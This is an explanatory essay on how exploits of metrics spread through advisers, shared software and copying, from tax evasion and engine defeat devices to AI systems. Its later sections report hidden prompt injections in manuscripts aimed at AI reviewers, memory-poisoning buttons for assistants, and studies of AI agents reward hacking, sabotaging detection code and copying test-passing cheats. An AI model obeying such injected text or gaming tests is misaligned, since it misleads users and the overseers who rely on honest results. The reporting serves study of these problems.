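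Tax evasion clustered by accountant. In the first version, a taxpayer's evasion was 8.7% higher when average evasion among the accountant's other clients was one standard deviation higher. The researchers found no such link with similar taxpayers in the same area and line of business who used a different accountant.

To test whether clients choose accountants who suit them, the researchers studied people who had to find a new accountant because theirs had retired or closed. The paper's first version contained 183,300 such moves, and the researchers could measure evasion among both accountants' clients in about half of them. People leaving an accountant whose clients evaded a lot tended to join another of the same kind. Their own evasion before the move also matched that of the new accountant's existing clients in the same year. The new accountant could hardly have taught them anything by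 then, so this is good evidence that clients do choose accountants who suit them.

The researchers then asked whether accountants also pass on information. They measured how much income a taxpayer reported after the authorities had audited another client of the same accountant. The later version of the paper has a better test because it uses only audits that the revenue agency selected from records the researchers could also see. It leaves out audits by Italy's financial police, who also act on information from their investigations. Among taxpayers with similar records, the revenue agency's audits were as good as random.

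| Rise in a taxpayer's reported income | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| One year after their own audit | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| One year after an audit of another client | 1% | 1.5% |
| Over three years, after their own audit | 16.6% | 11.9% |
| Over three years, after an audit of another client | 9.7% | 2% |

The two versions agree closely about the first year but differ about the longer run. The later estimate of 2% is safer to use because it rests on more data and a cleaner set of audits, and the researchers call it conservative. But an average accountant has 31 clients, so the effect adds up. Battaglini and colleagues calculate that one audit raises the total income reported by the accountant's other clients by more than three times as much as it raises the income reported by the audited client.

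Audits are rare, so what accountants learn from them is worth passing on to clients. In the first version, the chance of an audit was about 1.7%. If that is the chance in a given year, a taxpayer would wait almost 60 years on average for an audit, while an accountant with 31 clients would see one about every two years. Clients seem to value what they hear, since they were less likely to leave an accountant after another client was audited.

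Neither version shows accountants teaching anyone to evade. A lenient accountant may still permit evasion that a stricter one would prevent, but the information that the researchers could detect passing through accountants made clients report more income. Many of an accountant's clients can therefore be evaders even when the information they get through the accountant discourages evasion.

### Lawyers, auditors and backdated options

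Company lawyers were well placed to spread the backdating of stock options, in which a company picks an earlier grant date when its shares were cheaper, because they helped set up option plans and many served other companies that granted options. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread* examined 13,912 cases, each one company in one year, between 1997 and 2006. It counted a company as a backdater if it later had to correct its accounts for backdating, and it identified the lawyers from a form that companies file to register shares for employee plans.

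Companies backdated in 6.07% of cases when their law firm had another client that had done so, and in 1.93% of cases when it had none, so the odds were more than three times as high. Much of the gap reflects other differences between the companies, including location and shared directors. After adjusting for these, the study found that the odds were 53 to 88% higher, which would raise a rate of 1.93% to between 2.9% and 3.6%.

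The study examined companies that changed law firms and found no support for the obvious rival explanation, which proved partly right in Italy, that companies wanting to backdate look for lawyers who will let them. This rules out a late search for lenient lawyers, but a company could have chosen easygoing lawyers years earlier for reasons unrelated to options.

Another possibility is that lawyers spread the correction, not the offense. A law firm that had seen one client correct its accounts might have urged others to check theirs, and backdaters with less careful lawyers would then be missing from the count. The study looked for hidden backdating among companies that never made a correction, by counting grants to chief executives on days when the share price was at or near its lowest for about a month. Among clients of large law firms, 19.9% had such a grant if many of the firm's other clients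 had backdated, compared with 15.3% otherwise. This suggests that the link isn't only due to which companies corrected their accounts, though some of those grants must have fallen on low-price days by chance.

Bizjak and his colleagues doubted that lawyers played a prominent part, because the authorities had taken no action against any outside law firm. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread* argues that regulators pursue company officers, who are responsible for the accounts. The lack of cases against lawyers is therefore weak evidence that they were uninvolved. But a statistical link can't show what a lawyer said to a client, and the study leaves open whether lawyers knowingly let the practice continue or spread it inadvertently by mentioning what other clients did.

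The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Auditors Helped Spread Stock-Option Backdating* (2022) reports that backdating spread among clients of the same local audit office, with no sign that it passed between different offices of the same firm. A comparison of whole firms could miss this, because if only a few offices were involved, their clients would barely affect a national firm's average. That may be why the share of clients that backdated varied only from 1.4% to 3.7% among large audit firms, a range that chance could explain, compared with zero to about 14% among large law firms. The local office may therefore be a better guide than the firm to who learned from whom.

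### Papers and stars for sale

Scientists can raise their publication counts through careless work, as in Smaldino and McElreath's model, or by buying authorship of a paper. Businesses called paper mills produce fake or very poor papers in bulk and sell places on the author list. A paper counts only if a journal publishes it, so the trade also needs brokers who can place papers, and it helps to have an editor who lets them through.

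Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, traced these connections. The journal *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so they could look for editors whose papers were later retracted unusually often. They identified 45 editors who had handled about 1.3% of the journal's papers but about 30% of those it retracted. Some of these editors also handled one another's submissions. Editors who repeatedly accept one another's bad papers look more like a group working together, though a run of retractions alone could mean that an editor was gullible.

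The same study followed a broker that offered customers publication in a list of journals. Databases that index scientific journals sometimes drop a journal over quality concerns, and a paper published there then loses much of its value to the buyer. When this happened to journals on its list, the broker added others. Its customers could then move to another journal on the list, while a scientist who depended on one corrupt journal would have had to start again.

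Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all scientific papers about every 15. At those rates, suspected paper-mill products would multiply by 16 in six years and retractions by about 3.5, so retractions would fall further behind each year even as they increased. The growth rate for paper-mill products is the least certain of the three, because it is based on papers that investigators only suspect, and more people have been looking for them.

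A similar trade exists on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Users can give a project a star, and many people treat the number of stars as a sign that it is popular and trustworthy. Sellers offer stars in bulk from accounts they control. In *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, He and colleagues (2024) searched activity from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except give stars, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at nearly the same time. They found that suspected fake stars increased sharply in 2024. Most of the suspected stars promoted short-lived projects that contained malicious software.

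Other projects apparently bought stars to attract real users. He and colleagues found that this helped for less than two months and then became a burden. If exploits spread only by copying, one that disappoints its users should fade, because there is little visible success to imitate. But a seller collects the fee in advance and can keep finding new customers. Many buyers of BLIPS also faced demands for back taxes, interest and penalties, but by then KPMG had sold it 186 times.

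### When intermediaries slow the spread

The Italian accountants show that an adviser can spread caution. Battaglini and colleagues also describe an American experiment by Boning and others, which involved more than 12,000 firms suspected of failing to hand over payroll taxes. Some received a visit from a tax officer and others a letter. Other firms that used the same tax preparer as a visited firm paid more in the next quarter, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak, and letters had no such effect.

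Advisers can also help stop a practice they once spread. After the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 drew attention to irregular company accounts, local audit offices went from spreading backdating to stamping it out, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They could warn clients through the same contacts that had spread the practice. Advisers who merely tolerate a doubtful practice have little reason to defend it once it threatens their own position, but a firm that has built a sales force around one has more to lose by stopping.

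Some sellers want few clients because each new user makes the exploit worth less to the others. In the consultant example, the trick was worth $4,000 to each supplier however many used it. Suppose instead that it wins a fixed amount of extra work, worth $160,000, which its users share equally. The consultant could then charge at most $160,000 in total, whether to a single client or to 40 who gain $4,000 each. Serving one client costs $60,500 and serving 40 costs $80,000, so the consultant does best by selling to one supplier and keeping quiet. Exploits that improve a position in a ranking often work like this. Tax shelters usually don't, because one person's deduction doesn't reduce anyone else's.

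KPMG limited its sales for a different reason, to avoid attracting the IRS's attention. It initially authorized only 50 sales of BLIPS. Clients had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before a meeting, and staff explained the firm's products on whiteboards and took back any written material before the client left. But the firm abandoned the limit for the prospect of more fees. The same thing happened with SC2, which one of the firm's experts remembered as a product for a few large companies. By December 2001 the marketing list had 3,184 names, and he warned that selling so widely would bring unwelcome attention.

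This secrecy also hinders copying. The Norwegian shareholders could explain their holding companies to any relative who asked, but a BLIPS client who kept to the confidentiality agreement could not. A seller may therefore bring an exploit to people who would never have found it, while preventing them from sharing it for free.

Sales on this scale also leave a record. KPMG had a list of the 186 buyers of BLIPS, and because they had all used essentially the same design, a single IRS notice covered them all.

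## How do shared software, templates and training data spread an exploit?

KPMG had to persuade each of its 186 BLIPS clients separately. A software company doesn't have to do this, because its next update can deliver an exploit to every firm that already uses the product. If 30 of the 200 suppliers use the scheduling software, adding the date-extending feature raises the adoption share by 15 percentage points on the day of the release, even though none of the 30 has learned the exploit or decided to use it.

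A supplier can therefore honestly deny moving any dates even though its software is moving them. But the vendor can remove the feature from all 30 suppliers with one more update, which nobody can do with a trick that clerks have taught one another.

### Engine software from one supplier

Before a new car model goes on sale, a laboratory measures its exhaust while the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Regulators publish the pattern so that anyone can repeat the test. Pollution during the test is the metric, and low pollution on the road is the goal. A defeat device makes the car behave differently in the test than on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using one in its diesel cars, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

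Volkswagen had a reason not to run the engines cleanly all the time. Feeding exhaust gas back into a diesel engine cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the standard required 120,000.

*How They Did It*, a 2017 paper by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains how the device worked. Bosch, a parts manufacturer, made the cars' engine controller and wrote its software. Carmakers adapted the software to each model by setting constants such as temperatures, speeds and times. The researchers found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code.

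When the engine started under ordinary conditions, the software used its test settings by default. It tracked how long the car had been driving and how far it had gone, and compared these figures with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered by each moment of a test. A car that had strayed outside every pair could not be following any of those tests, so the software switched to the settings for normal driving. Bosch's documents called this check the "customer-specific acoustic condition".

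Contag and colleagues then searched 926 versions of the controller software and found a potential device of this type in 406 of them. These versions spanned eight years and more than a dozen models from Volkswagen and its sister brands Audi, Seat and Skoda. In 247 of them, the researchers confirmed that the check changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. These are counts of software versions, and one version can run in every car of a model.

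Refinements spread the same way. In 2005 the software did not compare the car's progress with any test profiles, but it used five in 2007 and seven by 2009. Some versions for the Passat from December 2014 also checked the steering wheel's angle, presumably because the wheel isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. Californian regulators were already investigating Volkswagen by then.

The Fiat 500X had the same Bosch controller, but its software used a timer and contained no trace of Volkswagen's curves. The car has a trap that collects nitrogen oxides and needs regular cleaning, which burns extra fuel. For the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started, the software allowed cleaning on one schedule. After that, it allowed only a second schedule, which cleaned the trap less often. The researchers note that the timing of the switch matches the length of standard emission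 tests. Bosch's documents labeled one schedule "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving".

There is strong evidence that shared software spread one exploit across the Volkswagen group, but much weaker evidence that it spread an exploit from one carmaker to another. Fiat's device worked on a different principle, and it is unclear from the code whether Fiat asked for it or Bosch suggested it. But Bosch supplied both carmakers and had written code to treat tests and ordinary driving differently, which each could turn on by entering numbers.

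Whoever at Bosch wrote separate schedules for approval and real driving must have understood the distinction, but may not have known what a carmaker would do with it. The carmakers chose the constants. For example, six software versions for Volkswagen's Amarok pickup from April 2013 had test-cycle matching switched off, and four from the next month had it switched on. Drivers had no practical way to find out, and even an official test could hardly reveal a device designed to recognize such tests.

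Volkswagen publicly admitted using defeat devices. Fiat Chrysler denied in February 2016 that its diesel cars could detect a test, and still had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study appeared. BloombergNEF reported that Bosch declined to comment on the study. When car owners claimed earlier that Bosch employees had conspired with Volkswagen to hide the software, Bosch dismissed the claims as "wild and unfounded".

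Contag and colleagues got Bosch's documents from websites where car enthusiasts trade them, so they couldn't be certain that the documents were authentic. But they checked that key parts of the Volkswagen documents matched the code, and their findings on the Fiat agreed with tests by the German authorities. Their search tool looked only for Volkswagen's kind of device and would have missed a timer like Fiat's, so the 406 versions are weak evidence of how common defeat devices were among other carmakers.

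### A rating agency's own software

Shared software can also spread exploits without containing one. If the software reproduces the metric, each user can test changes privately and keep those that raise the score.

Arrangers of collateralized loan obligations, a type of debt security, had such a tool. An arranger buys a pool of company loans and pays for it by selling debt in layers. If loans go bad, the bottom layer bears the losses first, so the top layer can be much safer than the loans themselves. A rating agency grades each layer, with AAA as the highest grade. The grade is a metric for the risk of loss, and it matters because many banks, insurers and pension funds face rules that favor highly rated debt.

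In 531 of these deals from 2000 to 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's rated about 71% of the debt by value AAA. The loans behind it had an average grade of B+, well below what investors consider safe. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) describes how the agency arrived at such grades.

The rating model simulated defaults in the pool of loans many times, then found a level of defaults that the pool had almost no chance of exceeding. For an AAA grade and loans lasting seven years, that chance was 0.14%, and in a typical deal the level was 41% of the pool. A layer could therefore earn AAA if its holders would still receive every payment with 41% of the loans in default.

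This method depends on estimating very rare losses, and small changes in the assumptions can change the estimates dramatically. The estimates are most sensitive to how strongly companies are assumed to default together. From December 2005, the agency's model used a correlation of 0.15 for two companies in the same sector and 0.05 for two in different sectors. If the true figures were higher, more companies would default in a bad year than the model allowed for, and the top layer would be riskier than its grade implied.

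Standard & Poor's gave arrangers its CDO Evaluator software for free. They could enter a planned deal, see roughly which grades it would earn and adjust it before the agency began its review. The software also calculated what percentage of the loans an arranger could remove without lowering the deal's grade. An arranger whose deal passed with 3% to spare could sell the same AAA debt backed by 3% fewer loans.

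The deals were very similar. Four combinations of grades accounted for 63% of them, and one combination alone for 40%. Benmelech and Dlugosz speculate that arrangers were using a standard model to get the highest grades at the lowest cost while giving investors what they wanted.

Investor demand could explain much of the similarity without the software. Investors could check a familiar structure faster, so arrangers had reason to imitate deals that had sold well. The limits on what could go into a pool were also nearly uniform. Most deals capped the share of complex securities, typically at 5%. The rating model added no extra penalty for exceeding the cap, so the software gave arrangers no reason to choose that figure.

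Other figures in the study also suggest that arrangers didn't cut every layer's protection to the minimum. According to the arrangers' own models, the median AAA layer could survive defaults of 48.5% of the pool, compared with a required level of 40.6%. Layers graded BBB, near the bottom of the safe range, had a smaller margin, with a median of 28.2% against a required 26.2%. The comparison is rough because the study had both figures for only some of the layers, but it fits the idea that arrangers trimmed the lower layers more closely than the top one.

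It is also uncertain whether the high grades misled investors about these deals. By early 2009 most of the downgrades had affected the middle layers, and the top layers had largely kept their grades. Other securities did far worse, including similar products backed by mortgages. Benmelech and Dlugosz report in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that there were more than 2,000 downgrades of complex securities in November 2007 alone, and more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities during the crisis. They suggest that some arrangers may have shopped around for the agency with the most generous grades, so shared software was probably not the only cause.

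A shared model makes errors more dangerous, because when arrangers all design deals with the same model, a mistake that makes one deal look too safe is likely to do the same for the rest. If each arranger had guessed at the agency's standards instead, some would have left wide margins and others narrow ones, and a mistake in the agency's assumptions would have mattered only for some deals.

None of this required secrecy. The agency posted the manual on its website, and arrangers knew in advance how most changes to a deal would affect its grades. Investors saw the grades but had little public information on how they related to loan quality. An arranger who believed the model was right would have been exploiting the metric without knowing it.

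### Ready-made text for AI judges

Language models have made it possible to share an exploit as a few lines of text. A model receives both its instructions and the document it is judging as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. An author can therefore hide an instruction in a document and hope that the model follows it. Anyone can paste the same instruction into their own document without understanding why it works.

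Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions of this kind in 17 research manuscripts, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors had posted them on a public website before formal review. The instructions told AI tools to review the work favorably, and white or tiny text hid them from human readers. They could work only if a reviewer gave the manuscript to an AI model, which some journals forbid.

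Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more and counted 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Seven contained the same short instruction word for word, and an eighth added only a phrase addressed to AI reviewers. Two had a slightly longer version. Three had a different sentence asking the model to recommend acceptance, and two had the longer version followed by that sentence. The last three shared a detailed outline of which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

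Two authors might independently think of the same short instruction, but they are unlikely to think of the same detailed outline. Two manuscripts contain both sentences, so either somebody joined two texts that were already circulating, or other authors each took half of a longer one. Lin concludes that the near-identical templates "suggest social transmission", but does not identify where the texts came from.

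Lin's search probably exaggerated how much authors reused the same wording, because looking for known phrases finds copies and tends to miss instructions written from scratch. Manuscripts with the same text may also share authors. The total of 18 certainly undercounts the practice, since an author could hide an instruction in the version sent to a journal and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

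It is less clear how often the trick works. Lin cites an experiment in which hidden text raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for critical comments. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper.

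Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study by Yang and colleagues that repeatedly changed the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments while keeping the scientific evidence the same. In another study it covers, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by 0.45 points on average. An author with access to a reviewing model is in much the same position as an arranger with CDO Evaluator. If many authors revise their papers with the same model, the papers may all drift toward the style it scores highly, and a search for suspicious phrases would not detect this.

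Companies have used similar methods on AI assistants. An assistant's recommendation is supposed to reflect a product's merits, so it serves users as a metric of quality. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to influence these recommendations through website buttons that offer an AI summary of the page. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stores this may favor the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the click.

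During a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

The requests used similar wording across industries, and Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made code. Programmers can download a package to add the buttons to a website, and plugins do the same job. The makers advertise these tools as a way to build a presence in the memory of AI systems. Microsoft believes the tools explain why the practice spread so quickly, which is plausible. But Microsoft doesn't report how many of the 31 companies used them or how common the practice was before they appeared, so some companies may have copied a competitor's button instead.

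Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't know how many recommendations changed as a result. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases a previously reported method no longer worked. Shared software helps the defense here, because the maker of an assistant can block a known trick for all its users at once, including those who never noticed it. Users may still need to delete entries that earlier clicks left in the assistant's memory.

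### Exploits learned from training data

An AI agent can pick up an exploit while working, from another agent's code or a shared memory. The model it runs on can also learn an exploit in training. Every agent that runs on that model can then use the exploit, as can the products that other companies build on it.

This kind of learning can happen in two stages. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, which may include descriptions of how to cheat on programming tests. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a check scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior, including reward hacks, more likely.

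The first stage matters because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. Suppose a model makes 16,000 attempts at tasks with a flawed test. If it tries a particular hack once in 10,000 attempts on average, it will probably try it once or twice, and there is about a one in five chance that it will never try it. A second model that has read about the hack and tries it once in 100 attempts will try it about 160 times, even before any reward. Each success makes the model more likely to try the hack again, so the second model may soon be cheating on most tasks.

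MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested this sequence at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They took a model that had finished its first stage of training and trained it on artificial documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. In other runs, they put this information in the model's instructions instead. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own products, choosing tasks with known weaknesses.

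The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They were surprised that it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the tests. When they asked it to help write software to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In some runs, they told the model during training that cheating on these tests was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other bad behavior fell by 75 to 90%.

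The cheating does not seem to depend on one company's model, since the four models that Hu and colleagues trained in the same two steps also learned it. But those models favored different exploits, so a description in the training data doesn't determine which one a model uses.

Learning to exploit one metric can make a model more likely to exploit others. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 examples of small, harmless cheats on tasks such as writing poems and simple programs. Each request included the scoring method, and each answer scored well by that method without doing the task well. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two versions of Qwen3 to imitate these answers.

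The trained models also cheated in settings that the examples hadn't covered. They tended to choose graders who knew less about the subject, and when the researchers let them write the rule for scoring their own work, they wrote rules that gave themselves high marks. A model may therefore learn a general habit of looking for weaknesses in whatever check it faces, and fixing the test it first learned to cheat on would not remove that habit.

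Taylor and colleagues trained their models on finished examples rather than with reinforcement learning, so their experiment leaves out the stage in which a model discovers that a hack earns reward. They describe the evidence as preliminary and call for tests on more realistic tasks.

These experiments tested only the middle steps between a public description of an exploit and a product that people use. They show that a model can learn about an exploit from documents, that rewards can turn this knowledge into regular cheating, and that training on some exploits can lead to others. In both experiments that used documents, the researchers supplied the text themselves, so they could make sure the model read enough about the exploit. A real description might be a few posts among billions of pages.

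The first step, in which descriptions of an exploit enter training data, is partly inferred. Many descriptions are public, and warnings about an exploit add to them. Lin's article prints the hidden instructions in full, for example, and Microsoft's report includes several of the requests it found. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the web, so the training data probably includes some of these descriptions, but outsiders usually can't check whether it includes a particular document.

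The end of the route is the least certain, because none of these studies traced an exploit from a public post into a model that a company then released. Developers also check models for cheating before release and try to train it out, and MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with weaknesses that a developer would normally want to fix.

If a released model used a publicly known exploit, that alone would not show where the model learned it. Many exploits are as simple as ending a program early, which is ordinary programming knowledge, and a model could learn by trial and error that this fools a test. The most convincing evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without the public descriptions, and comparing how often each version cheats. An easier method would be to check whether the model's exploit repeats an arbitrary detail from one public description,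 such as an odd file name, that the model would be unlikely to produce otherwise.

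## Do AI agents copy one another's exploits in experiments?

An AI agent can pick up an exploit it never learned in training by reading what another agent did during a task. Imitation is much easier to study in AI agents than in taxpayers or company directors, because a researcher can run hundreds of copies of the same agent, show an exploit to some of them and compare the results. Vaid did this with agents that write code, as did Hu and colleagues. In both sets of experiments, many agents used an exploit after seeing it, but the results conflict on which models are most likely to do so.

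### A problem that honest code cannot pass

Vaid took the problems from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a collection built to make cheating unmistakable. Each is an ordinary programming problem with a file of tests that the agent can see, but one of the tests requires a wrong answer. For example, if the task were to add two numbers, the test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail that test. To pass it, an agent would have to write something like a special rule that returns 5 when both inputs are 2.

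The instructions forbade agents from changing or bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. Agents could run the visible tests as they worked, so they had plenty of opportunity to notice the problem.

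In the team version, each agent could also open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system marked a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. Since correct code always failed these tests, the system marked honest work as rejected and cheats as accepted.

Vaid used software to flag suspicious submissions. Language models then read all the flagged submissions and a tenth of the others, without being told which version of the experiment each agent had been in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents, so most of the results describe how that one model behaves.

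### The first cheat and the ones after it

Of the Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, a third cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, largely because their instructions included a sentence about how the system accepted code. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

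That comparison may exaggerate the effect of copying. Agents are more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, so when one agent on a team has cheated, the rest might have cheated anyway. Vaid's later experiments avoid this by planting the record in advance. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents for each entry in the table.

| Model | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheat | After seeing one | After seeing three |
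|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing the first cheat accounted for most of the increase in cheating, and seeing two more added only 4 to 10 percentage points. An exploit that spreads like this can be taken up by others before it is common. Luna's rate of 44% with no cheat in view is far above the 7% for agents working alone. The acceptance sentence is probably the reason again, since lone agents who received it also cheated 44% of the time.

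Vaid pooled ten comparisons, covering 1,779 agents, and found that seeing a teammate's accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. For a model that otherwise cheats 7% of the time, that would mean a rate of about 90%. A second way of pooling the data gave an odds ratio of 63, which would mean a rate of about 83%. The effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models, but not in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

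In one comparison, agents were also more likely to copy a cheat written by another agent (48 of 84) than one written by the experimenters (11 of 84). Experiments that rely on cheats written by people may therefore underestimate how readily agents copy one another. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but perhaps a cheat by another agent looks more like code that the agent reading it would have written.

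### A second problem and larger networks

To test whether agents that copy a cheat on one problem also cheat on another, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record both times. The agents had to write a new cheat for the second problem, so they had kept the idea and not just the code.

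The effect depended on the agent remembering the first problem. When a fresh agent had only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it hadn't. Most agents that saw an accepted cheat on the first problem had presumably cheated on it too, so they may have been continuing their own behavior as much as following a teammate's. That behavior seems not to carry over when the notes leave out how the work was done.

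Vaid used the networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, to test whether a cheat could spread beyond one team. Vaid also planted 64 agents in each network that always submitted correct code, leaving 191 to act freely. Agents saw their neighbors' code without labels. In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later.

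The planted cheater can't have started all of this cheating. Eleven percent of 191 is 21 agents, and the planted cheater had only six neighbors, so an average of at least 15 agents per network cheated without having seen a cheat. Vaid noticed that some agents had cheated before any of their neighbors and ran another experiment to find out why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, but almost none did when the record was empty. An agent that sees honest code fail can learn that it doesn't pass, and so has a reason to look for another way.

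This complicates the comparison between agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% of whom cheated, and agents without one, 2% of whom did. The 15 unexposed cheaters in that first round were about 8% of all the unexposed agents, so the 2% is presumably an average that includes networks where cheating was rarer. On a second programming problem, for example, none of 3,055 agents cheated in any round. If the 2% includes those agents, some of the gap between exposed and unexposed agents comes from the difference between the two problems.

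The rise from 11% to 30% therefore comes from one programming problem and, judging by the number of agents, about four networks. Cheating also reached more agents when Vaid linked them at random (34%) than when linked agents had neighbors in common (26%). Random links should help an exploit spread beyond a cluster where every agent has already seen it, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

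### Agents that learned to cheat in training

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but the planted code often came from an agent that had cheated on its own. Hu and colleagues started at an earlier stage, with models that had learned to cheat from documents and rewards.

The researchers first trained the models on about 49,000 documents that described three ways to fool a common program for testing code and called all three misaligned, meaning contrary to what developers want. They then gave the models ordinary training in following instructions, after removing examples that mentioned the tricks. Finally, they rewarded the models for passing tests on 1,461 hard programming problems, under instructions that didn't mention cheating. During this last stage, the models began using tricks that the documents had called misaligned.

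Two of these models were the sources in the experiments on spreading. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, usually added a file that changed how the test results were reported. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, usually ended the test run early. Models that went through only one of the two key stages, the documents or the rewards, passed on almost no hacks.

Hu and colleagues counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it met three conditions:

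- It contained one of the three known tricks.
- It passed the ordinary tests.
- It failed a stricter check, which ran the program without the testing software and compared its answers with the correct ones.

The definition needs both the first and last conditions because a program can contain a trick and still solve the problem, or fail the stricter check for an innocent reason. The researchers read 400 of the confirmed hacks and agreed with the label every time. But the definition leaves out other ways to cheat, such as writing the expected answers into the program, which uses none of the three tricks and can pass the stricter check.

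### Example code, feedback, shared memory and plans

Hu and colleagues tested whether 14 other models would adopt the tricks, using 163 problems that the sources had not trained on. In the simplest setup, they told the target model that its team kept a library of solutions that had passed the automatic tests, and showed it 3, 5 or 10 programs written by the source. These programs solved other problems, so the target could copy the trick or a way of writing programs, but not an answer.

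Other tests varied how the two agents interacted. In the feedback test, if the target's first program failed, the target saw the error report and could try again up to eight times. In the shared memory test, the source and target worked through 12 problems side by side, and the target could look up everything either agent had submitted and whether it had passed. In the planning test, the source wrote a plan in words and the target turned it into code.

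The table shows how often some of the targets produced confirmed hacks when the source was the Qwen model. The first two columns are for targets that saw ten example programs, and the last is for the version in which the source could revise its plan after each failure.

| Target model | Example code | Feedback after a failed first try | Shared memory | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
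| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

Comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them across a row, because the percentages in each column measure different things. For example, the feedback column covers only problems where the target's first program failed. Claude Opus 4.7 often hacked at its first attempt and passed, and the column excludes those problems, so its low figure there doesn't mean that feedback made it more honest.

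Even so, the rows show that no single test reveals whether a model will take up an exploit. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a hack from example code, but once its own program had failed, it hacked on about a quarter of the remaining problems. Llama-3.3-70B ignored the tricks in code and in memory, but carried them out on two-fifths of the problems when given a plan that called for them. Following a plan takes less insight than spotting a trick in another program. Every target in the planning test produced some hacks when the trained model wrote the plans, while plans from an untrained version of that model led to almost none.

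The form of the exploit also affected how often models hacked. When Claude Opus 4.7 saw ten programs by the Gemma source, it hacked only 18.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen source's extra file looks like a normal part of a testing setup, which a programmer might reasonably reuse. The Gemma source's command, which ends the program, has no obvious connection with the problem.

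In another experiment, the researchers built chains of six agents, all running the same model. The first agent saw programs written by the source, and each later agent saw only programs written by the agent before it. On the full set of problems, honest solutions tended to replace the hacks along the chain. On problems that the model failed at least half the time when working honestly, there were fewer honest solutions to pass on, and the hacks survived in several chains.

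Hacking on these hard problems increased in the chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that started from the Gemma source. The agents began to place the early ending inside normal-looking code and add comments explaining why it was there. These comments became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next, although no agent was instructed to persuade anyone.

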